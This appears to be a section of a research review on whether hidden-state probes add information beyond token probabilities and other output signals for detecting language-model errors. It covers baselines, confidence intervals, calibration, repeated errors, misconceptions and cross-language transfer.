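6. Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, for which difficulty is identical.

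The third requirement is easy to violate. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that earlier versions of the study had inflated results, partly because a random split put related examples on both sides. The fourth requirement matters because small differences, such as those in HaluNet's ablation, mean little without an interval.

It also helps to decide in advance how large a gain would matter. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) required a lead of 0.05 in AUROC over the strongest baseline without hidden states. On hard mathematics problems, their probe reached 0.81 with both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Boosted decision trees using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's lead was statistically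 clear but below the required margin. Logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse than the trees, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe's lead look larger.

### A strong baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, designed their experiment to measure the gain from adding hidden states to a baseline detector. The baseline uses logistic regression to merge the scores of five classifiers, which use the answer itself, its format, its text, the prompt, and a set of token probabilities and measures of agreement between samples. The combined detector differs only by adding a sixth score, from a classifier on the hidden states at 70% of the model's depth.

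The team tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, the model sees the description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to give its catalogue number. An answer counts as wrong if it contains a number that doesn't exist. The other task is multiple choice. The last column of the table, calculated from the AUROCs, shows how much the hidden states reduced the share of right–wrong answer pairs that the baseline ranked in the wrong order.

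| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Gain | Fewer misordered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 | 24% |
| Llama, multiple choice, fuller baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

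All five gains have 95% intervals above zero. On the recall task, a hidden-state classifier with an AUROC of 0.944 added less than 0.002 to the baseline. There was little room for improvement because the catalogue number alone gave 0.983 for Qwen. The same numbers could appear in the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were real. The last column suggests the hidden states were more useful on this task than the small gains imply.

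In the other direction, adding the baseline to the hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.047 and 0.060 on recall and by 0.020 and 0.015 on multiple choice. Neither source was redundant, although the baseline included much more than token probabilities.

The multiple-choice results also show that a gain can be large because the baseline is weak. Llama tended to explain its choices, but the original baseline included only the text of the chosen option. Adding the full response improved the baseline and cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and agreement measures from both detectors, the gain grew but the combined detector got worse.

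The measured gain also depends on the classifier. With Qwen, replacing the logistic regression on the hidden states with a small neural network reduced the multiple-choice gain from 0.029 to 0.005, with an interval that included zero. The hidden states were the same, so a test with only the neural network would have wrongly suggested that they were nearly redundant.

### Difficulty and length in a looped model

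Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe used hidden states from three layers on each pass, or 24,576 numbers in all. The baseline used what Kirin calls surface features, mainly the length of the text and the model's confidence in its tokens.

The first test used 680 solutions to 170 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Surface features had an AUROC of 0.731, hidden states 0.745, and both together 0.797. Adding hidden states to surface features therefore raised the AUROC by 0.066, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.112.

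This evidence that the signals complement each other is weaker than it looks, because Kirin later found that the labels were unreliable. Solutions had a limit of 224 tokens, and many reached it before giving an answer. On 600 other problems, 61% of solutions counted as correct under that limit. With twice the limit, 94% of the solutions that gave a readable answer were correct. The probe may therefore have been partly predicting which solutions would run too long.

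The second test used logic questions about whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. On 599 fresh questions, the reported gain was 0.095 (0.012 to 0.177), but it fell to 0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098) when Kirin added prompt length and the number of proof steps to the baseline. On an earlier set of 680 questions, the same control reduced the gain only from 0.111 to 0.106. The two sets therefore give different estimates of how much of the probe's advantage comes from recognising hard questions.

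The 0.095 is also only the hidden-state probe's lead over the baseline, not a true incremental gain. Kirin had reduced the surface features and hidden states to principal components together, which left the surface features with almost no weight, and the "combined" probe had the same AUROC as the hidden states alone, 0.782. Later tests reduced only the hidden states this way.

#### Before the model states an answer

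Of 1,557 audited logic answers, 56% stated the correct conclusion within the text given to the probe. Kirin therefore ran another test on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping only solutions that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probabilities of the same tokens.

That large lead shrank once the baseline included difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the baseline of token log-probabilities and six facts about the question scored 0.681, and hidden states scored 0.683. Combining everything scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (−0.006 to 0.109). This baseline was unusually demanding because one of the six facts was the correct option, which a detector in use would not have.

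Comparing two answers to the same question holds question difficulty constant. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs (64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the log-probabilities and question features. This is good evidence that the hidden states contained information beyond difficulty and token confidence.

The visible text also contained much of this information. A simple classifier based on word and character frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, and DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model fine-tuned for the task, ranked 72% correctly. Both may have been detecting how soon the answer came. In 78% of all 237 pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the rest.

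The within-question result is also limited to one task and one model. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on logic questions with a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, but both intervals include 50%. Once all four sampled answers to a question were finished, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how many of them agreed.

Other work also finds that difficulty accounts for much of what probes predict. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most 3 points better than the best baseline built from the prompt and the question's category, a difference within the variation between test folds. Their lead was larger, at 7.4 points, for separating refusals from invented answers. The paper's explanation is that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so the hidden state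 must encode the refusal, while correctness also depends on facts about the world.

### Sensitivity to irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, compared a probe with trained baselines on the same resamples, but their label was sensitivity to irrelevant details rather than hallucination. Their benchmark, DECOY, contains 155 families of physics problems. The four versions in each family differ only in a detail that can't affect the answer, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. A family counts as sensitive if changing the detail lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5 nats, which divides its probability by about 1.65 or more. A family can be sensitive even when the model answers all four versions correctly.

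The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B on 135 families, 70 of them sensitive. A probe on layer 18 at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.760, and a classifier trained on the entropy of the next token reached 0.727, a difference of 0.033 (interval −0.074 to 0.141). The probe's lead would have been 0.11 against a classifier that used only the words of the prompt, so the choice of baseline can greatly affect the comparison.

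Adding hidden states to a baseline of nine features raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137. But the baseline had probably overfitted, because it scored lower than entropy alone despite including entropy as a feature. The combined detector scored only 0.045 higher than entropy and 0.012 higher than the probe. Mishra and colleagues also chose layer 18 because it did best among 28 layers on the same families, which favours the probe.

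### Programs written by a diffusion model

Diffusion language models start with masked positions and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes on these models could predict which programs would pass their unit tests. They compared only attempts at the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty could not explain the results.

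The probe had no consistent advantage over the probability-based scores. With DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy and 0.798 for a score based on the probabilities the model gave the finished program after its tokens were masked again. With Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the log-probability of the program.

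The DiffuCoder comparison uses only 95 attempts at 19 problems, and the probe's score comes from whichever layer did best on that same data. The team's resampling code counted each problem only once even when it drew that problem several times, so the resulting intervals are unusable, as the team acknowledges. They also didn't train a classifier on both signals, so we can't tell from their results whether the probe and entropy catch the same failures.

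### Calibration before and after rescaling

A probe can also be better calibrated than an output signal that ranks answers equally well. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model and the probability the model stated in its answer had almost the same AUROC, 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability.

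Part of a probe's advantage comes from being trained on labelled answers to output a probability of error. Platt scaling can similarly train any other signal by fitting a logistic regression to its score. This changes the probabilities but normally not the order of the answers.

Shi and colleagues applied it to six confidence signals for Qwen3.5-9B. Two were probes, and the other four used only outputs such as sampled answers and stated confidence, without token probabilities. The table uses the paper's names for these four.

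| Signal | Calibration error, before | After | Brier score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Frequency | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Direct mean | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| Computed confidence | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

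Before rescaling, the better probe led the best output-based signal by 0.024 in Brier score. After rescaling, the lead was 0.003, and all four output-based signals had lower calibration error than either probe. Entropy's very large error before rescaling means little, because entropy isn't a probability.

These averages over several datasets can also hide problems within each one. In the same study, rescaling other models' stated confidence and agreement signals reduced the overall calibration error to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

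DECOY's probe and entropy classifier were both trained on labels, so comparing them is fairer. The probe had the better Brier score (0.204 against 0.214), and the entropy classifier had the lower calibration error (0.091 against 0.104). At a threshold that flagged 10% of the stable families, entropy missed 64% of the sensitive ones and the probe missed 71%.

### What wide intervals leave open

To show that a signal is redundant for practical purposes, a study needs an interval that lies entirely below the smallest gain worth having. An interval that includes zero isn't enough. Kirin's interval of −0.031 to 0.098 is compatible with no gain, but also with one larger than the gains of about 0.05 reported for earlier combined detectors. If the smallest gain worth having is 0.02, the recall results of Li and colleagues qualify, with upper limits of 0.003 and 0.008, partly because the baseline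 was already almost perfect.

An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so narrow intervals require a lot of data. DECOY would need about 3,900 families instead of 135 to measure the difference between its probe and entropy to within 0.02. Li and colleagues measured their multiple-choice gain for Qwen to within 0.01 with 1,750 questions. The number of wrong answers often matters more than the total number of answers. In Kirin's second set of logic questions, only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong.

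Resampling the test questions doesn't capture uncertainty from the choice of layer, randomness in training or errors in the labels. Kirin repeated the analysis of the second logic set 31 times, changing only how the software broke ties when dividing questions into cross-validation groups. The gain stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but the interval excluded zero in 16 of the 31 runs.

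## Which errors each signal catches and misses

A signal that adds little on average can still be valuable if it catches a kind of error the other misses. The table sorts answers by how much probability the model gave them and by whether a probe on the hidden states flags them. The examples are only illustrative, and two come from Cheang, Chan and colleagues' *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025).

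| | Probe raises no alarm | Probe raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **High output confidence** | "Barack Obama was born in Chicago." The model may have recalled a strong but false association. Most other answers in this cell are right. | "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The hidden states may encode the right answer, or the probe may recognise a hard question or a typical misconception. |
| **Low output confidence** | "The capital of Australia is Canberra", when several other wordings were likely. The model may be unsure only about phrasing, or the probe may have missed a guess. | "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland." The model probably lacks the fact and guesses. It could also be a true answer about an obscure person. |

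Hidden states can help most with confident errors that set off the probe. Neither signal catches a confident error that doesn't.

### When the probe and the output disagree

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made the first close study of such disagreements. They used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, and gave each question two possible answers. A query picks the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. A probe, here a logistic regression on the last layer's final hidden state, picks the answer it rates as more likely to be correct. They distinguish three kinds of disagreement:

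- In confabulation, the query gives a confident wrong answer and the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", the query is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right. Liu and colleagues keep the quotation marks because they do not claim that the model intends to mislead.
- In heterogeneity, the query does better on some questions and the probe on others.

They also averaged the two probabilities, choosing the weights on 500 validation examples. The table shows accuracy on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and true-or-false claims (CREAK). A blank means averaging did not improve on the probe.

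| Dataset and model | Query | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate every time, but "deception" was common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many confident mistakes. On BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's lead to better calibration. In most disagreements, one of the two was unsure of the answer, and a well-calibrated probe can get slightly more of these cases right even if the hidden states hold no clear record of the truth.

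The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled answers while the queries used the model without further training. Querying GPT2-XL after fine-tuning it on correct question-and-answer pairs beat probing the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. BoolQ was the only dataset where the probe still led, by 1.7 points.

Averaging helped in four of the six cases, but the gain exceeded 0.3 points only on SciQ. On CREAK, the queries were barely better than guessing, so including them could add little. Liu and colleagues infer from the gains that the hidden states must hold some information in a form a linear probe can't use. The gains could also arise because the probe used the state after the answer, while the query used probabilities computed before and during it.

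### Common misconceptions

Probes have their largest reported lead over output signals on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. Cho and colleagues compared a probe with three output-based methods on this dataset. One of those methods, P(True), asks the model whether an answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True". The table shows the AUROC of each method.

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
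|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

The gap closes on ordinary question sets. With Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER (a set of claims to verify), while centroid distance reached 0.91 to 0.97. The gap on TruthfulQA is large, but its exact size is uncertain because P(True) scored 0.48 in this comparison and 0.64 in the table.

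Misconceptions produce this pattern because a language model learns to predict text, and people often write down popular errors. If many writers call Sydney the capital of Australia, the model will give "Sydney" a high probability, and it may also label the answer true when asked. Its probabilities then measure how common a belief is. In an ordinary science quiz, the wrong options are mostly things that nobody believes, so the more common claim is usually the true one.

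A probe can avoid the problem because it learns from labels. If the hidden states of popular errors differ from those of true answers in any consistent way, the probe can learn the difference, even if the model never uses it to produce its output.

The experiment also favors probes over some competing methods. TruthfulQA supplies right and wrong answers to each question, and Cho and colleagues ran these through the models instead of having the models write their own. Semantic entropy gives only one score per question, so it can't rank a right answer against a wrong answer to the same question. The high AUROCs therefore show that a probe can separate true answers from common misconceptions when someone else has written both, but not how often it would catch a misconception in a model's own reply.

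### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. On SciQ, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters and the Llama models from 1 to 70 billion. Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

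For a fair comparison, one set contains only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones, with the same number of errors and the same number of right answers in each set. The table shows AUROCs averaged over TriviaQA and SciQ and over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The last row adds a probe on a second model, described below.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Drop |
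|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| Probe and second model's probe | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

All four types of detector did worse on self-consistent errors. For semantic entropy, this follows from the definition. The probe's drop is more informative because its training set contained self-consistent errors and nothing prevented it from learning their features, yet it still distinguished them less accurately from right answers.

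This is compatible with the TruthfulQA result because the two studies measure different things. Cho and colleagues measured how much better the probe did than output signals on one kind of confident error, while Tan and colleagues measured how much worse each detector did on confident errors than on other errors. In the second study, the probe's performance dropped less than that of the answer's probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset. On average, the probe's lead over that probability was more than 50% larger on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones. Both studies therefore support using hidden states to detect confident errors, although Tan and colleagues found that a probe still misses more of these than of other errors.

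Another probable reason the probe scores higher on TruthfulQA is that the wrong answers there share a theme, popular belief, which a probe can learn from a few hundred examples. Repeated errors on trivia questions are mostly unrelated. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data may cause some of these errors, but did not test this.

Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through a second model, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of its score and the score from a probe on the original model. This improved detection of self-consistent errors in all eight settings.

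Much of the gain from adding a second model may come from that model's greater knowledge. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on its own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a probe on Llama-3.2-3B raised this to 0.845, so even a smaller, weaker model added information. Using Llama-3.1-70B as the second model raised it to 0.879, but the best average put 85% of the weight on the larger model. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best average put all of the weight on the larger model, so the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer added nothing.

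### Sorting errors by type

If each signal suits a different kind of error, a detector might do better by estimating the kind first. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a probe and token entropy against several error types on 4,000 factual questions from PopQA. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and let the models answer "I don't know". Each model gave its most probable answer and five sampled answers.

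A wrong answer counted as having a reachable correction if at least one sample was right. The remaining errors counted as confident if at least four samples repeated the wrong answer and uncertain if at most two did. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and the output signal was the entropy of the first answer token. The table shows how much AUROC improved when a logistic regression combined both signals, compared with entropy alone.

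| Distinction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a right answer was reachable, wrong answers only | +0.12 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Whether a right answer was reachable, including "I don't know" | +0.30 | +0.16 | +0.38 |
| Uncertain or confident error | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 |

Entropy separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than the probe did, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 against 0.59 to 0.71. This makes sense because the model samples from the same probabilities that determine the entropy. The probe was also trained on a different task, predicting whether any of the six answers would be right.

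On that task the probe did better than entropy with Llama and Gemma. With Qwen the two had nearly equal AUROCs (0.877 and 0.879), but combining them raised the AUROC by 0.07 (0.06 to 0.08), so they must make different mistakes.

The results for wrong answers alone are less certain, because only 33 to 71 errors per model had a reachable correction. For Qwen, the interval includes zero. In the larger comparisons, abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the questions with no right answer, so the probe may largely have learned to detect when a model is about to say "I don't know".

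Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort errors another way in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They reword a question, change the instructions and vary the sampling settings. If the model answers correctly in any version, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty in at least one version, the error goes in a separate category. If it does neither, the error is a confabulation. *Cognitive Dissonance* uses the same term but defines it with a probe.

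The October 2026 study applied 14 earlier methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Methods based on words of doubt were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations. Among the methods based on uncertainty, those using internal states detected the most confabulations, while those comparing samples were best at correcting semantic illusions, because those are the errors on which a model's answers vary.

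These results provide little evidence about token probabilities, because the output-level signals in Kim and colleagues' work are mainly verbal expressions of uncertainty. They count an answer as confident if it contains no such expression, so "Sydney" would count as confident even if its probability were 0.30.

The groups are also small, with two methods using verbal signals and four using internal states, and one method belongs to both. The seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of confabulations on average, with a standard deviation of 26 points between methods. When the tested versions included an invitation to say "I don't know", the share of errors classed as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%. The detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, which suggests that errors that persist despite the invitation are also among the hardest to detect.

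### What a probe has learned

When a probe catches a confident error, the hidden states may represent the truth even though the output fails to express it. Alternatively, the probe may have learned to recognize hard questions or misconceptions, and would flag the error even if the hidden states didn't represent the truth.

Models make confident errors about facts they can state correctly elsewhere. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found such errors in Llama and Gemma models, where the wrong answers had high probability and low semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) reports that these errors form a consistent subset that noise cannot explain. But a model that can produce a fact in response to one prompt may not represent it while responding to another.

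*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about scientists that require two facts, and confirmed for some of them that the model could supply both facts separately. On these questions, Azaria and Mitchell's hidden-state probe detected errors with an AUROC of 0.67, which was better than semantic entropy at 0.52 but still far from reliable. If the model's hidden states had represented the right answer whenever it erred, the errors should have been easy to detect.

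#### Question difficulty

Question difficulty explains part of what probes detect, as the controls in the previous section showed. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes at different positions in the text. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe on the words containing the answer scored 0.85. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 0.77 and 0.83. So about 74% of the improvement over guessing with Mistral, and 82% with Llama, was available from the question alone.

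That early signal could reflect what the model has learned, or features of the question that any reader could see. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) notes that a detector can learn to predict success whenever a question offers two choices. It proposes a measure of the total effect of such shortcuts, because listing them would miss some.

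Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. They gave models prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and stopped the later tokens from attending to the name. They classed an error as associated with the subject if this changed the next-token probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. The table shows AUROCs for distinguishing each type of error from correct answers.

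| Signal | Llama-3-8B, associated | Llama-3-8B, unassociated | Mistral-7B, associated | Mistral-7B, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views, which involve no language model, detected unassociated errors about as well as the answer's probability did. Both signals probably detect these errors because the errors concern obscure people and places. Neither signal was better than guessing at detecting associated errors, which are more common for famous subjects.

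The probe's drop on associated errors fits the argument of Cheang and colleagues, but part of the drop comes from how they defined these errors. They selected errors that depend on the subject at least as strongly as a typical right answer does, so these errors and right answers were bound to look alike inside the model. The probe still scored above chance, at 0.69 and 0.63, so recall of the subject doesn't account for everything it detected.

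#### Comparing answers to the same question

A question's difficulty can't explain why a probe scores one answer to it above another. Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, and the chosen answers were more accurate than the model's most probable ones on all three tasks. For some types of error on TriviaQA, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points with Mistral-7B-Instruct. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still usually produce a wrong one.

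The largest gains come from questions that the team had grouped by how often the model answered them correctly. On questions that a model usually gets wrong, taking its most common answer does badly, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The team also didn't test choosing among the 30 samples by token probability, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe used information missing from the output signals.

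Their results for repeated errors are weaker. They trained probes to recognise each pattern of answers from the hidden states of a single answer. The probes identified questions with many different answers at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 on questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer.

Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA data also pairs right and wrong answers to each question, so question difficulty can't be the main reason for their probe's success. Answer length doesn't explain it either, since a probe that used only length scored 0.54. When they reworded the answers, the original probe still reached 0.93 on wordings it had not seen. It could still have learned what misconceptions have in common, because rewording an answer doesn't remove the misconception.

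Their other results are mixed. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question sets, as one would expect if it had learned the features of popular errors. But CCS, which looks for a direction in the hidden states that gives contradictory statements opposite values, reached 0.85 with Mistral-7B and 0.80 with Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA. CCS doesn't train on correctness labels, so it can't have learned from them what a misconception looks like. With the two GPT-2 models, it scored only 0.54 and 0.61.

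#### Finding the right answer in a hidden state

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) includes a task in which models had to report a value given earlier in the prompt alongside competing values. When a model chose the wrong value, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. The paper describes the right value as present but not used.

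This is strong evidence that the hidden state contained the answer, but it doesn't show that the probabilities lacked it, since the model computes them from the same layer. Ravulapalli and Chadha warned that the right value could have a recognisable pattern of logits without having the highest logit. The task also concerns information in the prompt rather than facts learned in training.

A probe may also respond to something other than the property it is meant to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that when a model answers truthfully, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained on such examples could learn either. The paper recommends separating the two in the training data. It also tested probes trained to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones. These probes still distinguished the instructions when the inserted responses contained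 no claims that could be true or false, so their high AUROC did not show that they detected lies.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar difference between how well a probe detects an error and how well it predicts the error's effect. They inserted a wrong intermediate result into a chain of arithmetic steps and had Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters continue from it. The probe detected the altered step with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model versions. When it predicted whether the altered step would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, its AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.53, close to chance. These last figures are imprecise because the models solved at most 31% of the unaltered problems, which left few right answers that could become wrong.

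The "saying" in the title refers to confidence stated in words. When asked for a score, the models almost always gave the highest or lowest value, and their answers were wrong about equally often in both cases. Goel and colleagues also measured six output signals, including entropy and log-probability, and none exceeded 0.70 at detecting the altered step. The experiment shows that hidden states can reflect a mistake in the text. Because the altered step was part of the prompt and the model hadn't made it up, the experiment doesn't show that a probe detects hallucinations better than token probabilities do.

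#### Changing the hidden states

If a probe has found a representation of truth that the model uses, shifting the hidden states along the probe's direction should change the answers. Cho and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 617 TruthfulQA questions held out from the probe's training. Shifting the states towards "correct" lowered the error rate from 56% to 52%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 61%. Shifting them in a random direction changed the error rate by less than a percentage point. The probe's direction affects what the model writes, but most of the errors remained.

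Sadeghi and Becker found that the hidden-state direction that best separates true from false answers on TruthfulQA is not the best one for changing the model's answers. They compared it with the difference between the average hidden states for true and false answers, with both directions disturbing unrelated text equally. The best direction for detection shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much. A probe can improve its score by using features that accompany true answers without influencing them.

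In the same study, moving the hidden states towards "unknown" turned 18% to 44% more of the uncertain errors on PopQA into abstentions, but only 2% to 5% more of the confident ones. If the hidden states marked confident errors as clearly as uncertain ones, one might expect this shift to turn more of the confident errors into abstentions.

The evidence suggests that hidden states contain some information about correctness that question difficulty doesn't explain, but the high scores on misconceptions don't establish that models generally represent the truth behind their confident errors. A more decisive experiment would train a hidden-state probe on ordinary factual errors and test it on misconceptions, using right and wrong answers to the same questions. It would compare the probe with a classifier trained on the words alone and another trained on the token probabilities. If the probe clearly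 outperformed both, neither difficulty nor familiarity with misconceptions could easily explain the result.

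## How the combination holds up on new data

Developers often apply a detector to subjects, languages or tasks that its training data did not cover. Combined detectors have an extra difficulty there because training also fixed how much weight each signal gets.

### How a useful signal can become harmful

Suppose a model answers most geography questions correctly and most obscure chemistry questions wrongly. A probe trained on both kinds of question can score well just by recognising which ones are about chemistry, but that doesn't help on new data that contains only geography questions.

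Entropy measures the same thing on any topic, but its typical size can change. Suppose right answers average 0.3 nats and wrong ones 0.8 in English, while in Arabic the averages are 0.9 and 1.4. Entropy may rank wrong answers above right ones equally well in both languages, but a threshold of 0.6 chosen in English would flag almost all the Arabic answers, including the right ones.

If one signal stops working on new data, the combination can do worse than the other signal alone. Suppose entropy separates right and wrong answers by one standard deviation in both the old and the new data, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 if the scores are normally distributed. Suppose also that the classifier gave the probe twice as much weight as entropy because the probe was more accurate on the old data. If the probe's score turns into random noise on the new data, the combined AUROC drops to 0.62.

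### A new language or a new set of questions

In CrossHallu, Alansari and colleagues measured how well HalluShift's three groups of features (hidden-state, attention and probability) detect hallucinations on new data. Their six models were Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), ALLaM-7B, Ministral-8B, Aya-23-8B, SILMA-9B and Qwen2.5-14B.

The models answered TruthfulQA in English, the same questions in Arabic, and HalluScore, an Arabic set that includes questions on culture, religion and mathematics. GPT-4o labelled the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample of 180. Each detector was a small neural network trained on roughly 600 answers and tested on roughly 200. The team trained every version six times with different random seeds.

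The table averages the published AUROCs over the six models and over all the train-and-test pairs of each kind.

| Features | Same data | New questions, same language | New language, same questions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.684 | 0.647 | 0.556 | 0.560 |
| Attention | 0.620 | 0.585 | 0.611 | 0.581 |
| Probabilities | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.578 | 0.542 |
| Hidden states and attention | 0.681 | 0.652 | 0.593 | 0.598 |
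| Hidden states and probabilities | 0.708 | 0.676 | 0.582 | 0.605 |
| Attention and probabilities | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.637 | 0.595 |
| All three | 0.715 | 0.687 | 0.605 | 0.619 |

Hidden states are the best single group as long as the language stays the same. Adding probabilities to them raises the AUROC by 2 to 5 points in every column, so probabilities still help under all three kinds of change. The benefit of hidden states is less stable. Adding them to probabilities raises the AUROC by 6 to 9 points in three columns, but by less than half a point when only the language changes. In that column, attention and probabilities do best without hidden states, which lower the AUROC by 3 points when added.

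Much of this reversal comes from one model, SILMA-9B, whose hidden-state features had AUROCs of 0.32 and 0.43 across languages, so they ranked answers the wrong way round. Without SILMA, combining all three feature groups gives the highest cross-language average (0.639, against 0.622 for attention and probabilities), and hidden states alone do about as well as attention. Detectors for other models transferred much better between languages. Phi-4-mini's full detector scored 0.780 on Arabic after training on English and 0.776 after training on Arabic.

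Alansari and colleagues also shuffled one group of features at a time in the test data to see how much the full detector relied on each. Within a language, the detector depended mostly on hidden states. Across languages, shuffling any one group made little difference.

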